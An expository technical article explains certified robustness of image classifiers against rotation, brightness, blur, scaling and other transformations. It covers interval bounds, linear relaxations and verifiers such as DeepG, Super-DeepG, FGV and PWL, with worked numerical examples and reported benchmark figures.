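# Certified robustness to rotation, brightness, blur and other image transformations, and its limits where human judgment defines the allowed changes

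## What a robustness certificate says, and how a transformation defines its set of images

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Research on the subject relies mainly on three public image collections. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). ImageNet contains ordinary photographs, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

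These networks can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on slightly altered ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model answer wrongly, and calls this the most broadly accepted definition. The best-known kind is made by adding a faint pattern of noise, computed with knowledge of the network. But an attacker can also rotate the picture slightly, blur it or darken it.

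Even crude changes like these can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) tested a standard ImageNet classifier that labelled 74.4% of 500 test photographs correctly, shifting the brightness of each photograph at random by up to 40% of the pixel scale in either direction. The paper reports that accuracy fell to 21.8%, though its detailed results attribute that figure to a guided search. For purely random shifts, with a single wrong answer counting as failure, accuracy was 31.6% with ten draws per photograph, 26.6% with twenty, 21.6% with fifty and 19.6% with a hundred. It fell to 18.4% when the researchers concentrated the draws near the two ends of the range. The classifier therefore labelled 92 of the 500 photographs correctly under everything they tried, but these tests can't show how many of the 92 it would get wrong on the next draw.

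Testing can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness. A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed transformation of the image will change the model's answer.

### A claim about every image in a set

Write x for the original image, h for the classifier, and S(x) for the perturbation set, meaning the set of changed versions of x over which someone wants to claim robustness. A certificate is a proof of this statement:

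h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in S(x).

A certificate is hard to prove because it covers every image in S(x), and S(x) normally has infinitely many members. Researchers therefore restate the claim as a minimization problem that a computer can work on. Let y be the correct class and f_y(x′) the score that the network gives it on an image x′. For each other class j, the margin is f_y(x′) − f_j(x′), and the prediction stays at y exactly as long as every margin stays positive. The task is to find the smallest margin over S(x), or a provable lower bound on it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, sets up the problem this way for noise of limited size, and *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses the same criterion for rotated and rescaled images. For example, if the network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 4.1 for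 "cat" and 2.3 for "dog", the margin is 1.8, and the verifier has to show that this margin stays positive for every image in S(x).

A certificate of this sort applies to only one image, and every other image needs its own proof. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate holds. The label must be checked because a classifier can give the same wrong label to an image and all its allowed transformed versions.

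Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy against the worst change in the set, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. In one of the *TSS* experiments, Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier to withstand contrast and brightness changes of up to 40% each. Its certified accuracy was 61.4%, and its accuracy under their strongest attack was 68.4%. Of 500 images, 307 had a proof and 342 withstood the attacks. The 35 images that withstood the attacks but had no proof are undecided. Either the attacks missed a change that would fool the classifier, or the classifier is robust on those images and the method couldn't prove it.

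### Soundness, completeness and chance

A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, is sound if it never certifies an image for which a bad change exists in the set, and complete if it certifies every image for which none exists. Both terms come from logic. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from the standpoint of formal verification, takes them from program analysis, where they describe tools that check software for errors.

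In practice, soundness matters more than completeness. A verifier without soundness is a testing tool, since it may certify an image that isn't robust. A verifier without completeness is still useful, but when it fails to certify an image, the image may be fragile or the verifier's estimates may be too loose to show that it isn't. Completeness is also hard to compute. The *SoK* survey by Li and colleagues notes that exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Even for approximate verification, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify a fixed fraction of the perturbation size that an exact method would certify. Nearly all verifiers for large networks keep soundness and give up completeness, and much of the research tries to reduce how much robustness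 they fail to certify as a result.

A second distinction is between deterministic and probabilistic verifiers. A sound deterministic verifier never issues a false certificate, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability that the user fixes in advance. The randomness comes from the verifier's sampling, not from the images, and the limit on the error applies to each input separately, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for inputs on which the sampling tends to go wrong. In *TSS* the limit is 0.1% per image, which allows an average of at most 0.5 false certificates over 500 test images.

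Whether a small chance of a false proof is acceptable depends on the use. One false proof in a thousand would hardly matter to someone sorting holiday photographs. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), however, work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA on networks that find the runway while an aircraft is landing. They require deterministic guarantees, so in *Certified geometric robustness* they exclude methods based on random sampling.

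A proof that holds with high probability is easy to confuse with a proof about a probability. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that keeps running tests until it can prove a statement about how often something happens, such as that fewer than one in a thousand random changes alter the prediction. Such a statement can be true even when some changes do alter the prediction, and an attacker who looks for those changes may well find them. The certificates discussed here rule out every such change inside the set, and chance affects only how sure one can be of that.

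### The set and the human judge

So far S(x) could be any set of images. For a proof about S(x) to be worth having, the images in it should keep the content of x, which requires a notion of content. Tramèr and colleagues introduce a labelling oracle O, an idealized human judge. Given any array of pixels, O returns its true class, or the symbol ⊥ if the picture shows nothing on the list of classes (a digit oracle would return ⊥ for a photograph of a shoe or for static). The ideal perturbation set is then the human-defined set, which contains all images to which O gives the same class as it gives x. An adversarial example in the broadest sense is any image x′ with h(x′) ≠ O(x′).

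O is not a formula, so Tramèr and colleagues approximated it in their experiments by showing images to a group of people. They counted the label as changed when more than 70% of the group agreed on a new one. This works for a hundred images, but not for a proof about infinitely many, because people cannot judge each one.

Every robustness certificate therefore rests on two assumptions, and the proof itself establishes neither of them. One is that somebody has written the set down, in a form a computer can reason about. The other is that every member of the set keeps the true class, so that O(x′) = O(x) for all x′ in S(x). If the second assumption fails, the certificate still holds as mathematics, but it now guarantees a mistake, since the classifier provably gives its old answer to an image that people would call something else. (Researchers have found such images, and a later section takes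 them up.)

The usual way to satisfy the first assumption is a norm ball, the set of all images whose distance from x is at most some radius ε:

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces the pixel-by-pixel differences to one number. The Euclidean norm squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The maximum norm takes the largest difference. A norm ball can be defined in one line and works for any classifier. If ε is tiny, the second assumption is plausible too, because nobody can see the change. Much of the early work on certificates used norm balls for these reasons.

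For changes like brightness or rotation they are a poor fit, and a little arithmetic shows how poor. Take a CIFAR-10 image and add 0.1 to every pixel value. To a person it is the same picture, slightly brighter. Its Euclidean distance from the original is

√3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5.

A norm ball needs a radius of at least 5.5 to contain this harmless image, and a ball that large also contains many other images. For example, changing a patch of 6 by 6 pixels by half the full brightness range in all three colours moves the image a distance of only √(36 × 3 × 0.25) ≈ 5.2, and a patch of that size can cover an animal's face in a picture 32 pixels wide. The certificate would have to hold for such a patch at every position, and for every other pattern within that radius.

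For an image of ImageNet size, the brightness shift of 0.1 is a Euclidean distance of about 38.8. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with the bird replaced by a pineapple, at a distance of 19 from the original, and one of a hermit crab replaced by a strawberry, at a distance of 22. If their pixel values also run from 0 to 1 and their images are the same size, both altered images are closer to the originals than slightly brighter copies would be.

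Under the maximum norm, a brightness shift of 0.1 has a distance of exactly 0.1, but the ball of that radius also includes images in which all 3,072 numbers change independently. A classifier has to be far more stable to withstand all of those changes than to withstand a brightness shift, which moves the numbers together. The maximum norm does not work for rotation, because a small turn can change a pixel from 0 to 1 where a white shape meets a black background. The distance is then 1, and the ball of radius 1 around any image contains every possible image.

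### Transformations with a few parameters

The alternative is to describe the change itself. A parameterized transformation is a function φ(x, α) that takes an image x and a few numbers α, such as an angle or a brightness shift, and returns the changed image. If A is the range of parameters that one wants to cover, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { φ(x, α) : α in A },

and the certificate becomes the statement that h(φ(x, α)) = h(x) for every α in A. With A running from −30° to 30°, say, S(x) is a single thin curve through the space of 3,072 dimensions, and not a solid ball. The first assumption holds by construction, as φ is a formula. The second comes down to a judgement about the range, which is the kind of judgement people can actually make. A photograph of a car turned by 10 degrees is still a photograph of a car.

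Brightness and contrast are the simplest case. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues write the two together as

φ(x, (k, b)) = eᵏ · (x + b),

applied to each pixel value separately. The number b shifts the brightness, and k sets the contrast; writing the factor as eᵏ keeps it positive whatever k is. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 with b = 0.1 and k = 0.2 becomes 1.221 × 0.6 ≈ 0.73. Even a formula this short contains a choice. A bright pixel of 0.95 with b = 0.1 and no change of contrast becomes 1.05, which no screen can display. The formula lets that value stand, whereas an earlier certification method called Semantify-NN cuts everything off at 0 and 1. The two perturbation sets are different, and a certificate for one is not automatically a certificate for the other.

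Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings. The weight of a pixel at distance k is

G(k) = (1 / √(2πα)) · exp(−k² / (2α)),

where α is the square of the blur radius. When Li and colleagues certify ImageNet images for all α up to 36, they are covering blurs with a radius of up to 6 pixels.

Translation moves the image by a whole number of pixels across and down, which leaves an empty strip at the edge. *TSS* fills the strip with a mirror image of the picture's border. Filling it with black would be just as natural, but then moving the image right and back left would erase part of the picture, so two moves would no longer add up to one. Whether two applications of a transformation combine into one determines which proof methods apply to it.

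### Rotation and scaling

Rotation is harder than any of these because a rotated pixel grid does not line up with the original grid. Software therefore works backwards from each pixel of the new image, computing where in the old image its content came from and reading off a value there. Working forwards would leave holes, because some new pixels would receive nothing. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) splits the backward computation into three stages: the inverse coordinates, the distances to the neighbouring pixels, and the resulting values.

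Number the columns i and the rows j of a square image of width W from 0 upwards, so that the centre lies at c = (W − 1)/2 in both directions. A pixel (i, j) of the image rotated by the angle θ takes its content from the point (u, v) with

u = c + (i − c) · cos θ + (j − c) · sin θ

v = c − (i − c) · sin θ + (j − c) · cos θ.

This point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the standard remedy, mixes the values of the pixels around it:

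new value = Σ x(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|),

where the sum runs over all columns k and rows l of the old image. The two factors vanish for any pixel that is a full step or more away, so at most four pixels contribute, and the nearest counts the most.

For example, suppose a 5 by 5 pixel image with centre c = 2 is black except for one white pixel at column 3, row 1. We want the value at column 3, row 2 after a rotation by 30°. There i − c = 1 and j − c = 0, so with cos 30° ≈ 0.866 and sin 30° = 0.5 the formulas give u ≈ 2.866 and v = 1.5. The four neighbours of the point (u, v) contribute as follows.

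| Old pixel (column, row) | Weight | Old value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.134 × 0.5 = 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433 | 1 | 0.433 |
| (2, 2) | 0.134 × 0.5 = 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433 | 0 | 0 |

The new value is 0.433, a medium grey that appeared nowhere in the original image. Interpolation has smeared the white dot over several pixels. Rotating twice by 15° also gives a slightly different image from rotating once by 30°, because the second rotation adds more smearing.

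Scaling works the same way, with a simpler map. To scale an image by a factor s, the software takes the value of pixel (i, j) from the point (c + (i − c)/s, c + (j − c)/s) in the original. If the small grid is shrunk to half its size, with s = 0.5, the pixel in column 4, row 2 takes its value from column 2 + 2/0.5 = 6, which lies outside the image, so the pixel turns black.

Rotation also brings unknown content into the corners of the image. Li and colleagues handle this by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image before passing it to the classifier. Their certificates then hold however the camera or software fills the corners, but the classifier can't use anything outside the circle.

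Transformations can also be combined. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* treats a full attack as a spatial transformation, followed by bilinear interpolation and then a change of brightness and contrast. An attack defined by an angle, a brightness shift and a contrast factor has three parameters, far fewer than the 3,072 numbers in even a small image.

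### Why a grid of angles proves nothing about the angles between

With so few parameters it is tempting to skip the proof and simply try them all, or at least a fine grid of them. The 5 by 5 image shows what goes wrong. For any angle θ between 0° and 90°, the pixel in column 3, row 2 has the value

sin θ · cos θ,

because the weight of column 3 is cos θ and the weight of row 1 is sin θ. The value is 0 at 0°, climbs to 0.5 at 45°, and is back at 0 at 90°. Someone who tested only the two ends would see a black pixel both times.

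A toy classifier that changes its answer whenever this pixel exceeds 0.45 would pass tests at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, where the pixel's values are 0, 0.433, 0.433 and 0. Yet it fails at every angle between about 32° and 58°. A grid in steps of 10° would catch this failure, since the pixel reaches 0.492 at 40°. But if the threshold were 0.495, that grid would miss it too, and the classifier would still fail from about 41° to 49°. For any finite list of angles, one can construct a classifier that is right at each of them and wrong somewhere in between. A real network combines thousands of pixel values that rise and fall at different angles, so failures between tested angles can arise in many more ways.

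Enumeration can prove robustness when a transformation has finitely many possible settings. For example, there are 197 ways to shift an image by whole pixels within a straight-line distance of 8 pixels, including no shift. Running the classifier on all 197 is a complete and deterministic proof, and VeriVis works this way. But angles, brightness shifts and scale factors vary continuously, so there are always untested values between any two tested ones.

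Testing individual angles puts no limit on how much the image can change between them. If a verifier can show that no pixel changes by more than a certain amount over a step of the grid, and that changes of that amount don't alter the classifier's answer, then finitely many computations are enough to certify the whole interval. Cohen and colleagues accordingly divide the work into two steps. The first is to compute a region, as small as possible, that provably contains every image the transformation can produce. The second is to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout that region. The exact set of rotated images is too irregular to compute with directly, so the region always includes some images that no rotation produces.

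## Deterministic verification: enclosing every transformed image

The simplest region that contains every rotated version of an image is a box. The verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over the whole range of angles, and the box contains every image whose pixels stay within those limits. The usual method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a computation with a lower and an upper bound. For example, the sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7], and the first minus the second is [−4, −1]. The verifier can carry these bounds through the formulas for rotation and interpolation, and then through the layers of the network. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the image is certified.

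### Why interval bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic is fast, but its limits are too wide because it handles one operation at a time. The pixel from the 5 by 5 image above has value sin θ · cos θ at angle θ. Between 0° and 90° the sine and the cosine each range over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for their product. The true range is [0, 0.5], because the sine is large only where the cosine is small. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as the core weakness of the approach. Every intermediate result adds some slack, and a rotation with interpolation has many of them.

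Even a box with exact limits would be too large, because it treats the pixels as independent. Suppose a single parameter θ runs from 0 to 1, two pixels have the values p = θ² and q = θ, and the network's margin for the correct class is q − p + 0.1. Since θ² never exceeds θ on this range, the margin never falls below 0.1 and the prediction stays correct for every θ. But the box also contains an image with q = 0 and p = 1, where the margin is −0.9. No value of θ produces that image, but the proof fails because it has to cover every image in the box.

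A linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each pixel with two lines in place of two numbers:

A₁θ + B₁ ≤ pixel value ≤ A₂θ + B₂ for every θ in the range.

In the example, the line θ lies on or above p = θ² over the whole range. Replacing p with that line gives a margin of at least θ − θ + 0.1 = 0.1, so the proof succeeds. The two terms cancel because both refer to the same θ. An interval is the special case in which both bounding lines are flat.

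One way to find such lines is to bound each operation in the transformation (the sine, the product, the absolute value) with its own lines and chain the results. Semantify-NN splits the transformation into these operations and adds them as layers in front of the network, so that a verifier built for norm balls can process both together. But the bounds loosen from one operation to the next, and *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* describes the resulting enclosures as looser than those from methods that treat the transformation as a whole.

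Balunović and colleagues compared three methods: intervals, linear bounds they wrote themselves that work operation by operation, and their verifier DeepG, which fits lines to the complete transformation. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, intervals certified none of the images, the operation-by-operation bounds 14%, and DeepG 90%. For scaling by up to 4%, the figures were 0%, 23% and 75%. For shearing, which slants the image, they were 0%, 12% and 38%.

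### DeepG in three steps

Suppose again that a pixel's value is θ² as θ runs from 0 to 1, and that DeepG has to find a line below this curve.

It starts by sampling some parameter values, say 0, 0.5 and 1, where the pixel's values are 0, 0.25 and 1. It then solves a small optimization problem, a linear program, to find the line that comes as close as possible to the samples on average without rising above any of them. The line 0.5θ is a solution. It touches the first two samples and passes below the third. (It isn't the only one. The line θ − 0.25 has the same average distance from the three samples and happens to lie below θ² everywhere, but nothing in the samples favours it.)

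Between the samples the line 0.5θ is wrong. At θ = 0.25 the pixel's value is 0.0625 and the line is at 0.125, which is too high by 0.0625. DeepG therefore has to find out how far the line could overshoot anywhere in the range. The quantity to watch is the residual, the pixel's value minus the line:

r(θ) = θ² − 0.5θ.

The second step bounds how fast the residual can change. Its slope is 2θ − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so 1.5 is a valid Lipschitz constant. A real image has no such simple formula, but a constant still exists. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) includes a lemma that geometric transformations with bilinear interpolation have bounded derivatives with respect to each parameter. DeepG computes a bound by differentiating the transformation automatically and evaluating the derivative in interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic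 can make this bound loose, but that matters less here because the verifier then multiplies the bound by half the width of a small sub-interval.

In the third step, DeepG divides the range into sub-intervals, evaluates the residual at the centre of each, and subtracts the most that it could fall between the centre and the edge. With N equal sub-intervals, centres cᵢ, Lipschitz constant L and a range of total width W, the correction is

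δ = min r(cᵢ) − L · W / (2N).

With ten sub-intervals, the centres are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. The lowest residual among them is −0.0625, at 0.25. No point is further than 0.05 from a centre, so the residual can fall by at most another 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, and the correction is −0.1375. With a hundred sub-intervals, the allowance shrinks to 0.0075 and the correction to about −0.070, compared with a perfect correction of −0.0625. The line 0.5θ − 0.070 then provably lies below θ² at every point of the range, including those not sampled.

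DeepG needs less computation than a uniform grid. It starts with a coarse partition and keeps splitting the sub-interval with the worst bound until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance ε. In one example, Balunović and colleagues rotate an MNIST digit by angles from 0 to 45° (0.785 radians) and follow one pixel. Five sampled angles give the provisional lower line 1.07 − 0.90θ. The search for its worst violation returns 0.08. They add the tolerance of 0.02 and lower the line by the total, which gives 0.97 − 0.90θ.

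Balunović and colleagues also prove that with more samples and a smaller tolerance, the lines approach the pair that encloses the least volume. Few samples are enough in practice. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, a hundred samples and a tolerance of 0.1 certified 54.8% of images. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5% and added a tenth of a second. Ten thousand samples with a tolerance of 0.00001 took 46.1 seconds and certified 98.2%.

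### Passing the enclosure through the network

The lines so far bound the pixel values, but the certificate is about the network's scores, so the verifier has to carry the bounds through the network. Most layers compute weighted sums, and linear bounds pass through those without any loss. The activation functions between them are harder to bound. The usual one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's input could be either negative or positive, the verifier has to use straight lines to enclose a function that bends at zero. For an input x between −0.5 and 0.5, the output is at most 0.5x + 0.25 and at least both 0 and x.

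Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. One pixel, x₀, lies between 0 and 0.25, and the other, x₁, between 0.25 and 0.75. Two neurons compute

a = ReLU(2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₀ + 0.125),

and the scores are b − a for the correct class and −2a for the wrong one. Interval arithmetic puts a between 0 and 0.5 and b between 0.125 and 0.875. The correct score could then be as low as −0.375 and the wrong one as high as 0, so there is no certificate.

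The verifier can instead write out the margin before bounding it. The margin is (b − a) − (−2a) = a + b. Since a is never negative and b is at least x₁ − x₀ + 0.125, the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125, which proves that the margin is positive. This procedure, called backsubstitution, expresses the margin in terms of earlier and earlier layers, so that terms can cancel before the verifier inserts any numbers. DeepPoly, the network verifier that DeepG relies on, works this way, as does a similar method called CROWN.

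DeepG's lines let the verifier continue the substitution from the pixels to θ. It replaces each pixel with its lower line if the pixel's weight in the margin is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of θ, whose minimum lies at one end of the range, so the verifier evaluates it only at the two endpoints.

On a CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10° either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images, while intervals certified 28.4%. On MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30°, DeepG certified 87.8% and intervals 7.1%. These are percentages of the images that the network labels correctly, so they are higher than certified accuracy as defined above. The CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%.

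The training method greatly affected how many images could be certified. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tried to certify it against shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. DeepG certified 12% of images for the ordinary network, 46.5% after training with randomly shifted images, and 77% when training also included adversarial noise. Their explanation is that the slack in the enclosure acts like noise in the pixel values, so a network that tolerates noise also tolerates the slack.

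Larger networks are slow to verify. On two residual networks (deep networks with shortcuts between layers) of 312,000 and 558,000 neurons, DeepPoly took an average of 528 and 1,652 seconds per image for rotations of up to 2°. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds. But *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* calls the enclosure of the images the main bottleneck. The difference is probably due to network size. The time to compute the enclosure depends on the image and the range of parameters, while the time to propagate it grows with the network, and most experiments in this field use small networks.

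### Super-DeepG: the same lines without the search

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's three steps but replaces its two iterative searches with formulas that a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The new fit relies on the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since a line that touched none could be raised slightly to bring it closer to all of them. The program therefore takes each sample in turn and considers only the lines through that point, so only the slope is unknown. Samples to the right set a maximum slope, since a steeper line would rise above one of them, and samples to the left set a minimum. The average distance changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is always one of these two limits. It is the maximum if the chosen sample lies to the left of the average sampled parameter,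 and the minimum if it lies to the right. The paper prints these two cases the other way round, which contradicts the optimization problem it is solving. In the example, lines through the sample at 0 can have a slope of at most 0.5, the smaller of 0.25/0.5 and 1/1, so the candidate is 0.5θ. The program does the same for the other samples and keeps the best result.

For the correction, Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's selective splitting with a single pass over N equal sub-intervals. It matches DeepG's tolerance ε as long as N is at least L · W / (2ε), which is 75 for L = 1.5, W = 1 and ε = 0.01. Cohen and colleagues tighten the correction further by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each sub-interval. This helps a great deal in the example because the residual is nearly flat around 0.25, where it is lowest, and steep only towards 1, where it is far above zero. With local constants,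 ten sub-intervals give a correction of −0.0675, better than the −0.070 from a hundred sub-intervals with one global constant.

DeepG and Super-DeepG give nearly the same certificates. On the first 100 MNIST test images, with rotations of up to 30° either way, each certified 98%, every image that the network labels correctly. DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, each certified 65% on a network with 74% ordinary accuracy. That is 87.8% of the 74 correctly labelled images, the same share that Balunović and colleagues reported in 2019.

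Super-DeepG's speed-up of about 526 times over DeepG on MNIST reflects differences in hardware as well as the improved algorithm. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG ran on a CPU because it has no GPU version. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in its original paper. Someone who wants certificates still benefits from the time saved.

Super-DeepG also handles TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. On a network with 59% ordinary accuracy and no training for geometric robustness, it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, taking 3.73 seconds each. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 27%. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has twelve times as many pixels, and Cohen and colleagues report no results at that size.

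### Splitting the range, or a better shape

A single pair of lines over a range of 60° would be too loose to be useful, since a pixel's value can rise and fall several times within that range. All these verifiers therefore cut the range into slices, such as 60 slices of 1°, and certify each one separately. The whole range is certified if every slice is. These slices are different from the sub-intervals in DeepG's third step, which are used only to correct the lines within one slice.

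Splitting the parameter range into slices tightens linear bounds more than interval bounds. For the pixel θ², the gap between the best pair of parallel lines is w²/4 on a slice of width w. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the gap from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the interval on the steepest slice, from 0.9 to 1, is still 0.19 wide. On real images the advantage is smaller in slices where the interpolation has a kink, but the experiments still follow the pattern. When Cohen and colleagues cut the MNIST slices from 6° to 1°, Super-DeepG's certified accuracy rose from 86% to 98%. Raising the number of sub-intervals from 250 to 25,000 made little difference.

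FGV, the verifier from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, goes to the other extreme, combining the crudest enclosure, plain intervals, with a very large number of slices. It is fast because, in a rotation, each pixel's source coordinates and interpolation weights depend only on the angle and the image size, so FGV computes them once per slice and reuses them for a whole batch of images. The paper reports speed-ups of 60 to 42,600 times over earlier deterministic verifiers, and results for complete test sets of 10,000 images, where earlier work had used 100 or 200.

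At that speed a verifier can take part in training. The accompanying method, CGT, computes for each training image the worst-case scores over a range of angles, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all others. It then minimizes

κ · ℓ(scores of the rotated image) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores over angles from θ − ν to θ + ν),

where ℓ is an ordinary training loss, κ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness, and ν is half the width of the slice. Covering every slice for every image would take too long, so CGT draws a random θ for each batch and relies on many batches to cover the range. The paper applies the same idea to networks for autonomous driving, where the output is a number and the certificate bounds how far that number can move.

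On networks trained this way, FGV and Super-DeepG take about the same time on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 10°, FGV certified 63.2% of the test images in 1.04 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds each. Cohen and colleagues adjusted Super-DeepG's slices until the certified accuracies matched, so only the times can be compared. FGV needed 100,000 slices of 0.0002° each, while Super-DeepG needed 1,600 slices. On MNIST, FGV was about 85 times faster.

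On networks without such training, FGV falls far behind on rotations. For the CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy, it certified 19% of the images with slices of 0.0002° and 23% with slices of 0.00002°. Making the slices ten times smaller again raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image and left the rate at 23%. The gap is much smaller for scaling and shearing on the TinyImageNet network, where FGV certified 35% of images against small scalings and 47% against small shears, while Super-DeepG certified 36% and 48% in about a third of the time.

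*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* keeps the slices wide and improves the shape of the enclosure. Its method, PWL, uses several lines on each side of the pixel's curve. The lower bound at any θ is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. For θ² on [0, 1], two lower lines, 0.5θ − 0.0625 and 1.5θ − 0.5625, stay within 0.0625 of the curve everywhere. The best single lower line, θ − 0.25, is off by 0.25 at both ends. Extra upper lines would not tighten the upper bound in this case, because the lowest of several lines is straight or bends downwards, so it cannot stay above θ² and also dip below the straight line joining the endpoints of θ².

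PWL finds the lines by dividing the slice into parts and fitting one line to the samples in each part, while keeping every line on the correct side of all the samples in the slice. It then corrects the lines using Lipschitz constants, as DeepG does. The paper reports that PWL resolves up to 32% more verification cases than earlier methods.

The table compares the methods on rotations, using networks not specially trained for FGV. All the figures come from Cohen and colleagues, who could not run PWL themselves and took its result from the earlier paper.

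| Network and range | Method | Width of slices | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° (98% accuracy) | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| | Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| | PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| | FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° (74% accuracy) | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 |
| | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |
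| | FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 |

PWL is clearly tighter when the slices have equal width. Super-DeepG compensates for its simpler shape by using more slices, which takes less computation than PWL when there is only one parameter.

### What each extra parameter costs

Splitting works well for rotation because an angle is a single number. With d parameters, dividing each range into N parts produces Nᵈ cells, so a correction that needs 250 cells for an angle needs 62,500 for two parameters and about 15.6 million for three. The number of slices grows in the same way. For translations of up to one pixel in each direction, slices with a side of 0.2 make 10 × 10 = 100 squares. Super-DeepG's fit also takes more computation as d grows, because it tries every set of d + 1 samples. Cohen and colleagues argue that this enumeration is not a bottleneck, since ten samples are enough and geometric transformations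 have few parameters.

Combined transformations were harder for DeepG too. On CIFAR-10, it certified 54.2% of correctly labelled images against rotations of up to 2° combined with 2% shear, compared with 87.8% against rotations alone of up to 10°. On MNIST, it certified 34% against combined 5% scaling, 5° rotation, 5% contrast and a brightness shift of 0.01. Each figure comes from a network trained for that transformation, so the number of transformation parameters is not the only difference, but the rotation ranges are far narrower than the 30° DeepG could handle for rotation alone.

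Some problems with many parameters can be split into smaller ones. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) verifies networks that control a simulated machine using images of it. One such machine, Acrobot, is an arm whose first link rotates about a fixed point and whose second link rotates about the end of the first, so no single rotation of the image describes both. Estornell and colleagues divide the image into objects and run DeepG on each one with its own parameters. The first link needs one angle, and the second needs an angle and two shifts. The total computation is then the sum of the amounts for each object, rather than their product, as it would be if the objects were handled together.

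Combining the objects into one picture loosens the bounds somewhat. Each object has a mask α that is 1 where the object covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and each final pixel is a sum of products of masks and colours. DeepG gives linear bounds for both masks and colours, but the product of two linear functions isn't generally linear, so CROWN has to relax it again. At 100 by 100 pixels, bounding all the images the camera could see took 4.32 seconds for a single pendulum and 26.20 seconds for Acrobot. At 10 by 10 pixels, it took 0.12 and 2.34 seconds.

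Estornell and colleagues prove bounds on the machine's position, which is also different from proving a fixed label. They enclose all the positions the machine could reach after one step, then feed that enclosure into the next step. The bounds loosen as steps accumulate, most visibly for the second link. The method also needs a model of the machine's motion and a picture that divides cleanly into objects, both of which a simulator provides and a real camera does not.

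Ruoss and colleagues consider deformations in which each pixel takes its content from a nearby point, displaced by its own small vector. These include wobbles and local stretching as well as small rotations. Each vector has two components, so a 28 by 28 MNIST image has 1,568 parameters. Splitting the parameter ranges is infeasible, because cutting each one just once would produce 2¹⁵⁶⁸ pieces.

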